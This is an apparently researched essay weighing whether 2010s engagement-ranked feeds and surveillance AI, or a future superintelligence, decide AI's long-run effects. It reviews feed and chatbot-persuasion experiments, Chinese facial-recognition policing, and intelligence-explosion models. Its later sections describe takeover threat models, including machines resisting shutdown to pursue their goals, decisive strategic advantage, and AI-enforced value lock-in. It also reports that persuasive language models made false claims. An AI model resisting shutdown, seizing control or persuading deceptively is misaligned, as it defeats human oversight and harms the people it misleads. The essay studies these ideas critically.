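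The formulas support the premise about engagement fairly well. Every term is something a user might do on the platform, and none measures whether the user is better informed, or glad a day later to have read the post. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter apparently did not count how long people paused on a post, because counting it rewards trashy material that people cannot help staring at. By August 2026 X was counting it, at 0.004 per second, so thirty seconds of expected viewing added as much to a post's score as a 24% chance of a like. Still, engagement overlaps with users' interests. People often reply because they care about the subject, and the heavy penalties for reports and negative feedback push the feed towards what users say they want.

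Weights from 2023 and 2026 can't show what feeds rewarded in 2017, and outsiders can't confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes. But Facebook used a similar kind of formula in the earlier period. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in 2020. Employees made both decisions, and the second shows that a company can quickly reverse a ranking choice when it wants to. Any effects the choice had on politics in the meantime may be harder to undo.

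### Harris and Raskin

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology and wrote the "first contact" essay with Harari. In March 2026 Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification that social media was a "little baby AI" that only picked which posts people saw and in what order. He called it *misaligned*, meaning that its objective differed from what its users and their societies needed. In his view, this was enough to wreck democracies, shorten attention spans and produce an anxious and depressed generation.

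These are strong causal claims, and the interview gives little evidence for them. Harris uses them mainly as a warning that if so simple a system did so much damage, more capable AI built under similar incentives could do far worse. *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the Center for Humane Technology's summary of a talk he gave with Raskin, blames business models that reward maximum engagement and says that humanity is "poised to make the same mistakes" with language models.

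Harris and Raskin are the best-known source for the claims about feeds. Some readers conclude from those claims that the decisive moment has passed, but neither Harris nor Raskin says so. They turned to AI in January 2023, when people inside the AI companies called to warn them about GPT-4, which was not yet public. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin described the danger much as Bostrom does. "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI", he said, so whoever first automates the writing of AI code might gain a runaway lead. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025*, Harris denied that anyone has to build such a system. Countries know how to make cobalt bombs, nuclear weapons designed to leave lasting fallout, but have not built them. They also chose to do without lasers that blind soldiers.

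### Two posts that put the danger in the present

Two writers on internet forums argued that AI already had some control over humans, whereas an August 2022 comment thread or a podcast might suggest only that AI will take control from humans one day.

The 2023 post "We are already in a persuasion-transformed world" argues that social media companies use their platforms to study and manipulate people. A platform can show different posts to millions of users, measure how each of them reacts, including how fast they scroll, and keep whatever works. The post describes *multi-armed bandit* algorithms, which try several options and gradually shift towards the most successful. It argues that governments would want this power for information warfare and would have to use it secretly, and concludes that the world is probably already in a hazardous state.

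The first part has some basis, since platforms do collect enormous amounts of data on behaviour and constantly run experiments. The claims about covert manipulation are largely unsupported. The post says that the power of these techniques has grown tenfold every four years, but gives no measurements. It documents no case of a government or company secretly changing the values of chosen people. The argument that such operations exist rests on motive and opportunity, and because the post also says they must be secret, a lack of evidence can never count against the argument. Getting someone to reply to a post about buses is also very different from changing what that person values. Kokotajlo is more careful on this point, as he presents his scenario of AI persuasion tools as a possible future.

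Valentine's 2022 post "We're already in AI takeoff" seems from its title to make the same argument, but Valentine blames culture more than software. He thinks that clusters of ideas, such as ideologies and political movements, evolve to spread and protect themselves. He calls them hypercreatures, or *egregores*, an occult term for a being that arises from a group of people. In his view, they already behave like superintelligences with their own goals, and they survive partly by making their human hosts too confused to think clearly or work together. Building AGI would only be the last step, in which these forces move from human minds to computers and no longer need people. Valentine thinks everyone is watching for the moment when humans lose all control, and that they should instead focus on the present, while humans still have some.

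Valentine's hypercreatures are not superintelligences in the usual sense, since nobody has shown that a political movement can outthink the best humans at nearly every task. Readers of the post also objected that ideas change so quickly as they pass from person to person that complicated adaptations may break before selection can preserve them. Valentine replied that crusades and social movements show how powerful ideas can become. Those examples do show that ideas can be powerful, but a powerful idea need not be able to plan. Valentine also gives no reason to choose the late 2010s. Crusades are much older than news feeds, and if culture has been out of human control for a thousand years, then ranking software only sped up an old process.

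### The institutional version

Another version of the late-2010s argument focuses on the political economy of the technology industry more than on voters' beliefs. On this version, those years settled who builds AI, what they gain by building it, and whom they are racing. The sociologist Carrigan, in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, found it remarkable that Harris and Raskin could discuss a race between AI companies without discussing this political economy.

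Harris has since described the incentives well himself. In *Ask Us Anything 2025*, he explained that an AI company releases an impressive model, attracts millions of users, uses those numbers to raise money from investors, spends it on researchers and data centres, and trains the next model partly on what the users typed. Each company expects to end up under a rival's power if it slows down, so it considers lawsuits and social harm acceptable. Social media companies had already competed for people's attention in a similar way, and for them too the number of users could matter more than the year's profit.

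The AI industry took much of its present shape between 2014 and 2019. Google bought DeepMind, the laboratory behind AlphaGo, in 2014. In 2017, Google researchers published the *transformer*, the design on which today's language models rely. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, but in 2019 it created a for-profit arm and accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft. Advertising paid for much of this research, because it was the main source of revenue for Google and Facebook. Ranking systems and language models still share parts. For example, X (2026) states that its current ranking model adapts the transformer code of Grok-1, a language model.

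In July 2017, China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also aimed for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and a trillion in 2030. Later in 2017, the science ministry picked Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to lead work on particular applications. American officials and executives later cited the plan as a reason for the United States to move faster.

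The plan also presented AI as a means of keeping social order, and state surveillance was growing quickly. In Xinjiang, police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and to flag people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that the grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity. In the same year, the political scientist Steven Feldstein found that at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined were using AI for surveillance. Chinese and American companies each supplied many of them.

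Surveillance fits the argument better than news feeds do in one way, because it affects later decisions more directly, without depending on how posts change people's minds. A government that can find and detain its critics early will face less opposition to whatever it does with stronger AI, and it has little reason to give up its surveillance tools.

But "fixed" is too strong a word for the industry as a whole. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek were founded in 2023. American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which greatly shaped the rivalry, came in October 2022. A few companies and two governments have kept spending heavily to stay ahead of one another since the late 2010s, but it is not clear that this pattern began then. The Chinese plan was partly a reaction to AlphaGo and to American policy papers of 2016, and it announced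 goals that the government could have missed or abandoned. Even if the State Council had published nothing in 2017, Chinese companies and officials would still have had strong reasons to pursue AI.

### Can a social change settle the long-run future?

All versions of the argument face the same objection, which is that a change can be enormous for the people who live through it and still leave the distant future open. Radio helped the dictators of the 1930s address whole nations at once. By the 1950s West Germany, Italy and Japan were democracies with radios in most homes, although it took a world war to get there. If superintelligence is as powerful as Bostrom expects, its goals may shape the future regardless of the state of public debate when it arrives. A few hundred researchers, executives and officials may also be the ones who choose those goals, and a feed that misleads fifty million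 voters might have little effect on that group's decisions.

The best reply is that feeds are a risk factor in Dafoe's sense. They could shape the future without settling it by themselves, provided the damage lasts until superintelligence arrives. The few hundred insiders are also subject to politics, since voters choose the legislatures that decide whether to regulate their companies.

This reply holds only if the damage is hard to repair in the time available, and the evidence for that is mixed. Harari and colleagues argued that the time to act on a technology is before politics, the economy and daily life come to depend on it, and they think this dependence has already developed with social media. An experiment on X summarised by Nature Asia (2026) found that switching the ranked feed on shifted users' political priorities, while switching it off did little. But the Center for Humane Technology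 itself points to Australia, Denmark, Spain and France as countries moving to ban social media for children under 15 or 16, and says that 45 American states have passed measures on sexually explicit deepfakes (fake images made with AI). These laws are narrow, but they show that societies have not lost the ability to respond to AI.

Even if the damage lasts, it has to be very large for the late 2010s to be *the* decisive period. Suppose engagement-driven feeds reduced humanity's chance of handling superintelligence well from 70% to 60%. That would be an immense loss, and would make those years pivotal. But if later decisions could still move the chance anywhere from 30% to 85%, those decisions would matter more. For the late 2010s to be decisive, the chance would have to have fallen from 70% to something like 15%, with little that anyone could do afterwards to raise it. No proponent has offered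 evidence of an effect that large.

The institutional version can make the effect larger, because the same companies and governments may build superintelligence, and the race between them affects how carefully they do it. This version also depends on the race continuing. If the United States and China agreed on limits they could verify, that would show that people could still stop the rivalry of 2017.

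## What did narrow AI measurably change?

The case for the late 2010s depends on the claim that news feeds changed people's politics, which researchers have tested on tens of thousands of users. Economists have also measured how facial recognition affected Chinese policing and how AI affected hiring at American firms. Researchers have run the most experiments on feeds, partly because they can change one person's feed without changing another's.

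Many of these experiments measure *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Participants rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers often convert the results into standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.03 SD would move someone in the middle of the population past about 1% of other people, and a shift of 0.12 SD would move them past about 5%.

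### Switching the ranking off

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 American election. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran the experiment with outside academics. They gave a random part of each sample a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, and kept the rest on the ordinary ranked feed as a control group.

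*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that, compared with the algorithmic feed, the chronological feed on Facebook raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut the share of uncivil posts almost in half. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on both Facebook and Instagram. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, opinions on issues or political knowledge. The magazine Reason (2023) quoted their conclusion that the findings "rule out even modest effects".

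The margin of error was about 0.03 SD in either direction. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, so 0.03 SD is roughly one year's growth. Three months on a chronological feed is therefore unlikely to undo several years of growth in polarisation, but the experiment could have missed a smaller effect. Researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds in one companion experiment and cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in another. Neither change measurably reduced polarisation.

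Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. After the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so for part of the experiment the control group saw less untrustworthy news than usual. In other Facebook data, they found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views while the measures were probably in force. They think this could explain much of the difference between the two feeds in the experiment.

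Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but a reader could hardly have learned from this that Meta was changing the system halfway through the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues admit that their estimate is uncertain, since the dates do not line up exactly and election misinformation may have surged at the same time. Their objection also concerns what people saw more than what they came to believe. Still, it means the experiment compared a chronological feed with Facebook's ranking at its most cautious, so it provides little evidence about the effects of the ranking in 2017.

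In a well-known experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and found that an index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 SD. About half of the fall came from a single question on how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People's feelings towards the parties did not change significantly. Because the experiment tested Facebook as a whole, including friends and groups, it cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

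### Changing what the ranking favours

A chronological feed is a blunt alternative because it removes some bad posts but adds others. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead targeted the posts they suspected of doing harm. Their browser extension reordered people's feeds on X without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other party. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them, as did about 11% of the posts that participants normally saw.

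The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days, then moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others during the remaining seven. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that reduced exposure to hostile posts and 529 were in the one that increased it. Each experiment had its own control group.

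People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-run change in American attitudes. The margins of error are wide, and the true warming is likely between 0.15 and 4.06 degrees. Participants also felt less angry and sad while scrolling the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

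Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 election, they tried five new rankings on the feeds of 9,386 people, changing Facebook, Reddit and X at once. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Another added stories from 95 credible news outlets of varied political leanings.

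On average, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between the parties' feeling-thermometer ratings by 1.5 degrees. They had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but slightly more on X.

The 2020 experiment could have missed an effect as small as 0.027 SD, so the two results do not conflict. Reranking hostile content seems to affect people's feelings, but six months of the new rankings had no larger effect than one week of Piccardi and colleagues' treatment. The comparison is rough because the rankings differed and Stray and colleagues could not change what people saw on their phones, where most participants do most of their scrolling.

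### Switching the ranking on

The participants in all these studies had already used ranked feeds for years. The late-2010s argument is about what happened when platforms introduced ranking, and removing it may not reverse the effect.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that Nature Asia summarised, which came closest to testing the arrival of a ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 people to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, so some kept the feed they had, some switched to the ranked feed and some switched to the chronological one.

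Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched the ranking on moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of political opinions. About 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and affective polarisation did not change. When people switched the ranking off, none of their political attitudes changed significantly.

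Gauthier and colleagues suggest an explanation for this difference. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and people who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so those activists' posts stay in the feed after the person switches the ranking off. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the ranking contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

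If the explanation is right, the null result from 2020 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guess and colleagues only removed the ranking. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from people who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, and the difference remained, but they could not adjust for something like a stronger wish to be in control. Nearly all the movement was among Republicans and independents. The study also took place on X months after Elon Musk bought it. For the late 2010s, Gauthier and colleagues can only cite earlier work on Twitter's introduction of its ranked feed in 2016, which found that the feed already favoured right-wing posts. That work measured what people saw, and nobody ran a matching experiment on whether the feed changed their views.

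### Feeds and chatbots

If later AI is much more persuasive than feeds were, the late 2010s look less like the decisive period for AI's influence on opinion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive language models are in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

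A conversation of about nine minutes with a leading model shifted people's views by roughly 10 points, some 40 to 50% more than a 200-word written message did. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted them by about 16 points. A month after conversations with one of the models, around 40% of the effect remained. Filling the conversation with factual claims made it much more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

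The two effects are in different units. If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation (SD) of about 30 points, which is a guess, a 10-point shift is a third of an SD. That is nearly three times the effect Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks of ranked posts, and it happens within minutes. After a month, when perhaps 4 points of the shift remain, the two effects are about the same size.

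The choice of issues also matters, because people had no firm opinion on many of the 707. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had language models argue for real candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of television advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were closer to 10 points.

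Minute for minute, a conversation with a language model is far more persuasive than a feed. But billions of people opened feeds every day without being paid to listen to an argument. A chatbot also has to persuade people who can close the window when they notice that it is trying to persuade them. The experiments are evidence against the view that AI's power over opinion peaked in 2017, but they do not show that chatbots have already had a larger total effect than feeds.

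### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. It found that agencies bought more facial recognition after local unrest, with the largest increase in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that bought more AI later hired fewer police officers and moved towards hiring skilled desk staff.

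It is harder to find out whether the technology worked. Places that expect unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, since people are less likely to gather in a storm and police purchases don't affect storms. They tested whether good protest weather leads to less unrest where the police own more facial recognition than where they own less.

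The same weather produced less unrest in places whose security agencies had acquired more facial recognition technology. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect cities being richer or more modern. Past unrest did not explain it either. But the agencies were buying cameras at the same time, so some of the reduction may be due to the combination of the two. Fewer protests also does not necessarily mean that people had fewer grievances.

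The purchases also helped the firms. Two years after winning its first contract with an agency in a place with recent above-average unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a loop in which unrest leads to contracts, contracts give firms money and police data, and the better software that results makes the government harder to challenge.

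This is the best-measured example of narrow AI strengthening an institution during the 2010s, and the effect could last because the loop reinforces itself. Its importance for the whole country is less clear. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. The Communist Party had governed for more than sixty years before any of these contracts, so facial recognition may have made it easier for the Party to stay on its existing course.

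### Hiring in the 2010s

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, looked for the effects of AI in nearly all the job vacancies that American employers posted online from 2010 to 2018. They left out technology and business-services firms, many of which sell AI, to study the firms that use it. They estimated each workplace's *exposure*, roughly the share of its work in 2010–12 that AI could do.

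Their model includes two opposing effects. AI takes over some tasks, which reduces the need for workers. It also lowers costs, so the firm can cut prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that remain. In the simplest case:

percentage change in non-AI jobs = exposure × [−1 + (ερ − 1)π]

Here ε is how strongly customers respond to a lower price, ρ is how much of a cost saving the firm passes on to them, and π is the fraction AI saves on the tasks it takes over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do 10% of the work 30% more cheaply, ε is 3, and the firm passes on the full saving (ρ = 1). The bracket is −1 + 2 × 0.3 = −0.4, so the firm cuts 4% of its other jobs. At a saving of 50%, the two effects cancel out. AI that is only slightly cheaper than people is therefore the worst for employment, since it replaces them without making the firm much more productive.

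A workplace with one standard deviation more exposure to AI, about the difference between finance and mining, advertised 15% more AI jobs. More exposed workplaces also hired fewer people for other jobs, mainly between 2014 and 2018, which suggests that the savings from AI were too small to make up for the tasks workers lost to it. This decline was clear with only two of the three measures of exposure, and it is a correlation, since workplaces were not exposed to AI at random.

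Across whole occupations and industries, Acemoglu and colleagues could not detect any effect on employment or wages. Narrow AI was changing who some firms hired, but by 2018 it had not visibly changed the American labour market. On the test of breadth, work is one area of life where the late 2010s do poorly. (The result is about the AI of that decade and says nothing about language models.)

### What experiments on individuals can miss

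The feed experiments compare people who see different feeds but live in the same country, with the same politicians and newspapers. If ranked feeds changed those politicians and newspapers, the change affected both the treatment and control groups, so the experiments cannot measure it, even with a larger sample.

Some evidence of such changes comes from Facebook, which began in 2018 to give more weight to comments and reshares when ranking posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on the company's internal documents, that European political parties had complained that the new ranking pushed them towards more negative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Voters who had left Facebook would still have heard the angrier politicians on television.

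An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose hostility between two parties, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 40 in a country where everyone has a chronological feed. A ranked feed adds 1 point to its user's hostility. Once nearly everyone has a ranked feed, politicians and journalists adapt, and their new tone adds 5 points to everybody's hostility.

| Group | Own feed | Other people's feeds | Hostility |
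|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before ranking | Chronological | Chronological | 40 |
| Control group | Ranked | Ranked | 46 |
| Treatment group | Chronological | Ranked | 45 |
| People who never go online | None | Ranked | 45 |

The experimenters compare 46 with 45 and correctly report an effect of 1 point. But ranking raised the country's hostility by 6 points. If people also keep following the accounts the ranking introduced them to, the treatment group might fall only to 45.6, and the experimenters might detect no effect.

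The hidden part can also offset the measured effect. Suppose journalists react to angry feeds by writing more carefully, which lowers everybody's hostility by 1 point. The country's hostility then stays at 40 after ranking arrives, while the experiment still shows an effect of 1 point. So a small effect on individuals doesn't rule out a large effect on society, but it isn't a reason to believe in one.

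Friends cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds in 2020 still saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds and passed on. Stray and colleagues expect that changing a platform's ranking for everyone would reduce polarisation more than they measured, because less polarised people share less polarising posts and because politicians and other prolific posters would adapt. This prediction is reasonable, but their experiment could not test it.

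Long-run trends include effects that experiments leave out, and they count against the idea that feeds started affective polarisation in the United States, which was rising long before anyone had a news feed. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (2017), Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 polarisation grew fastest among the people least likely to be online, mostly the elderly. They later compared twelve rich countries and found that affective polarisation had risen in some since about 1980 and fallen in others, although social media reached all of them. These trends rule out feeds as the sole cause, but they are less informative about whether feeds made polarisation worse after 2012, because many other things changed in those years too.

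Ranking can affect political opinions, as it did on X in 2023. But the evidence makes it hard to argue that the ranked feed alone kept Americans hostile to each other, and that they would calm down within months of leaving it. Neither result comes close to showing the fall in humanity's prospects that would make the late 2010s decisive. None of these experiments measured whether voters or legislators became worse at dealing with advanced AI, and that part of the argument still has no direct evidence.

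To better test how ranking affects a whole society, a platform would have to change its ranking for everyone in some countries but not in others, long enough for politicians and newspapers to adapt. Even then, the test would only measure the effect on societies that had already lived with ranking for a decade.

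## Why do others hold that superintelligence is the pivotal event?

People who expect superintelligence to decide the future usually make three claims. First, AI will take over the work of improving AI, and its abilities will advance far too fast for human institutions to keep up. Second, whoever controls it, whether a company, a government or the AI itself, will then be able to overpower everyone else. Third, the winner will be able to make its choices permanent.

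A person can believe the first claim without the other two. But if all three are true, superintelligence would matter far more than any change in how voters feel about the other party.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so his "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, but he added a condition that is often left out, which is that the machine has to be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

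Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* added an argument about speed. Evolution tests its designs on living bodies, over many generations. Humans can imagine how a plan would turn out and drop it within seconds, so they have changed the planet much faster than natural selection could. Vinge expected a similar jump from minds that outdo human ones. (He also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came after 2030, and that date has not passed.)

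In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expressed the idea as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make further progress. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows as the system improves. An intelligence explosion follows unless recalcitrance rises as quickly, and most of the technical disagreement is about whether it does.

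Bostrom also argued that a very capable machine could have almost any goal. Any goal would be easier to reach if the machine had more resources and nobody could switch it off, so a machine whose goals differ from ours might compete with us for control. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the machine would win and everyone would die. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that this would happen because present training methods can't reliably give a machine the goals its makers intend.

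Even a machine with the right goals could bring change faster than institutions can respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In this scenario, three months pass between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev over Cuba. People would not think any faster, so it would be like living through the century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

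MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to cause an acceleration of about this size. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI's growth hardly affects the combined total while AI's share is small, but once the two are comparable, the combined total starts to grow at close to AI's rate. They add that superintelligence could not make every difficult decision for us, because some must be made before it exists.

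### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the power in the second claim a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough "to achieve complete world domination". The faster the technology improves, the fewer months ahead a laboratory has to be. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of the next. Its system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if AI's abilities double every year, and 64 times as capable if they double every month.

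The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to take over the world. The country had few bombs, a public tired of war and leaders who would have hated the idea. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might have fewer reasons to hold back, since it would have no voters and could staff a whole government with copies of itself.

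A lead can also disappear. Rivals can steal a model, hire the people who built it or work out the same method. The leader also needs factories, power stations and soldiers that it may not control. Bostrom's second claim therefore depends heavily on the first. If the intelligence explosion were slow, several groups would probably reach superintelligence at around the same time and have to bargain with one another.

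### Value lock-in

*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. No regime has ever achieved it, because rulers die, their successors want something else, officials reinterpret the founding texts, and foreign armies invade. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman asked which of these threats would remain for an institution run by AGI.

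They thought such an institution could deal with nearly all of them. Software does not age, and computers can copy information exactly, so the institution could store a detailed account of its values in many places, compare the copies and repair any that had changed. The account could include AI systems that judge new cases as the founders would have, and the institution would consult them before making a major decision or building a new AI. Loyal AI systems could run the police and the army, which would leave nobody to carry out a coup. If the institution was also far stronger than any rival, no outsider could remove it.

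Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that AGI would make it possible for an institution like this to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their conclusion assumes that engineers can make AI systems pursue the stored values faithfully and that some institution gains enough power to protect itself. Many countries, not only a dictator, could lock in their values this way by agreeing on a constitution, though any mistake in it might then be permanent too.

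Lock-in is the most extreme form of irreversibility, and it changes how Randall Collins's objection applies. By his reasoning, it matters little which company builds superintelligence first, because if that company never had, another would very likely have done so a year later. But if the first to build it can lock in its values, who that is may be the most important fact about the future.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects human extinction whichever company builds superintelligence first. If he is right, it hardly matters which company that is, and the turning point is whatever made it impossible to stop all of them.

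### A model of the feedback loop

Whether the first claim is plausible depends on how quickly research becomes harder. A simple model has two quantities. S is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful research AI can do on a given number of chips. R is all the research on AI software that anyone has done so far. The model assumes that

S = R^r

and that AI does all the research, so R grows at the rate S. The exponent r is the number of times software doubles each time the total amount of research doubles.

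Doubling S requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the software is twice as good and does research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If r is above 1, this factor is less than 1 and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though AI keeps improving AI. The first doubling in the table always takes 12 months.

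| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | about 2 weeks | 12 months | 57 months |
| All ten together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and an endless series, including the first doubling, would take only 41 months. Nobody expects endless doublings, so this means that progress would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before.

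The first doubling might also take much less than a year, because AI is easy to copy. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation by the researcher Tom Davidson. He assumes that 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. If research becomes a hundred times harder before AGI arrives, the next doubling would take 4 million years of work. But a company with enough chips to train AGI could then use a tenth of them to run 100 million copies. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, they would finish it in about two weeks.

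They could not divide it perfectly, which the model ignores. The model also treats r as constant, although r may fall as researchers use up the good ideas. And it starts from full automation, where AI develops the next generation of AI without any human intervention. The UK government's AI Security Institute calls this *recursive self-improvement* in its *Technical primer* (2026).

### What limited computing power does to the model

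AI researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A hundred million copies with no spare chips would spend most of their time waiting. A small change to the model allows for this:

growth of R = S^a × C^(1 − a)

C is the computing power available for experiments, which stays fixed. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures the extent to which better researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Each doubling of software now speeds up research by a factor of only 2^a, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last.

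With r = 2 and a = 0.5, the factor is exactly 1, so the explosion that fitted inside 41 months becomes steady growth, with one doubling a year. If a is 0.3, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. If a is 0, so that research can go no faster than the chips allow, each takes 41% longer. An explosion therefore requires r times a to be more than 1, as well as rapid progress in software.

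Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that there are ways around two obstacles, the compute that experiments require and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. For example, better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for training runs and experiments, so the same chips can run more of them. In the model this would make C grow along with S and restore some of the lost acceleration. Better algorithms would help less if researchers could only see the value of the best ideas in very large training runs, because testing those ideas would still take a lot of compute.

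### Thorstad's case against the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growth that Good and Bostrom described is unlikely. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argued that a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, and that its supporters have mostly offered stories about how it might happen.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also pointed to bottlenecks. If AI makes 90% of a research project instantaneous but the remaining 10% takes as long as before, the project goes only ten times faster. Physical limits on energy and transistor size would also eventually stop progress.

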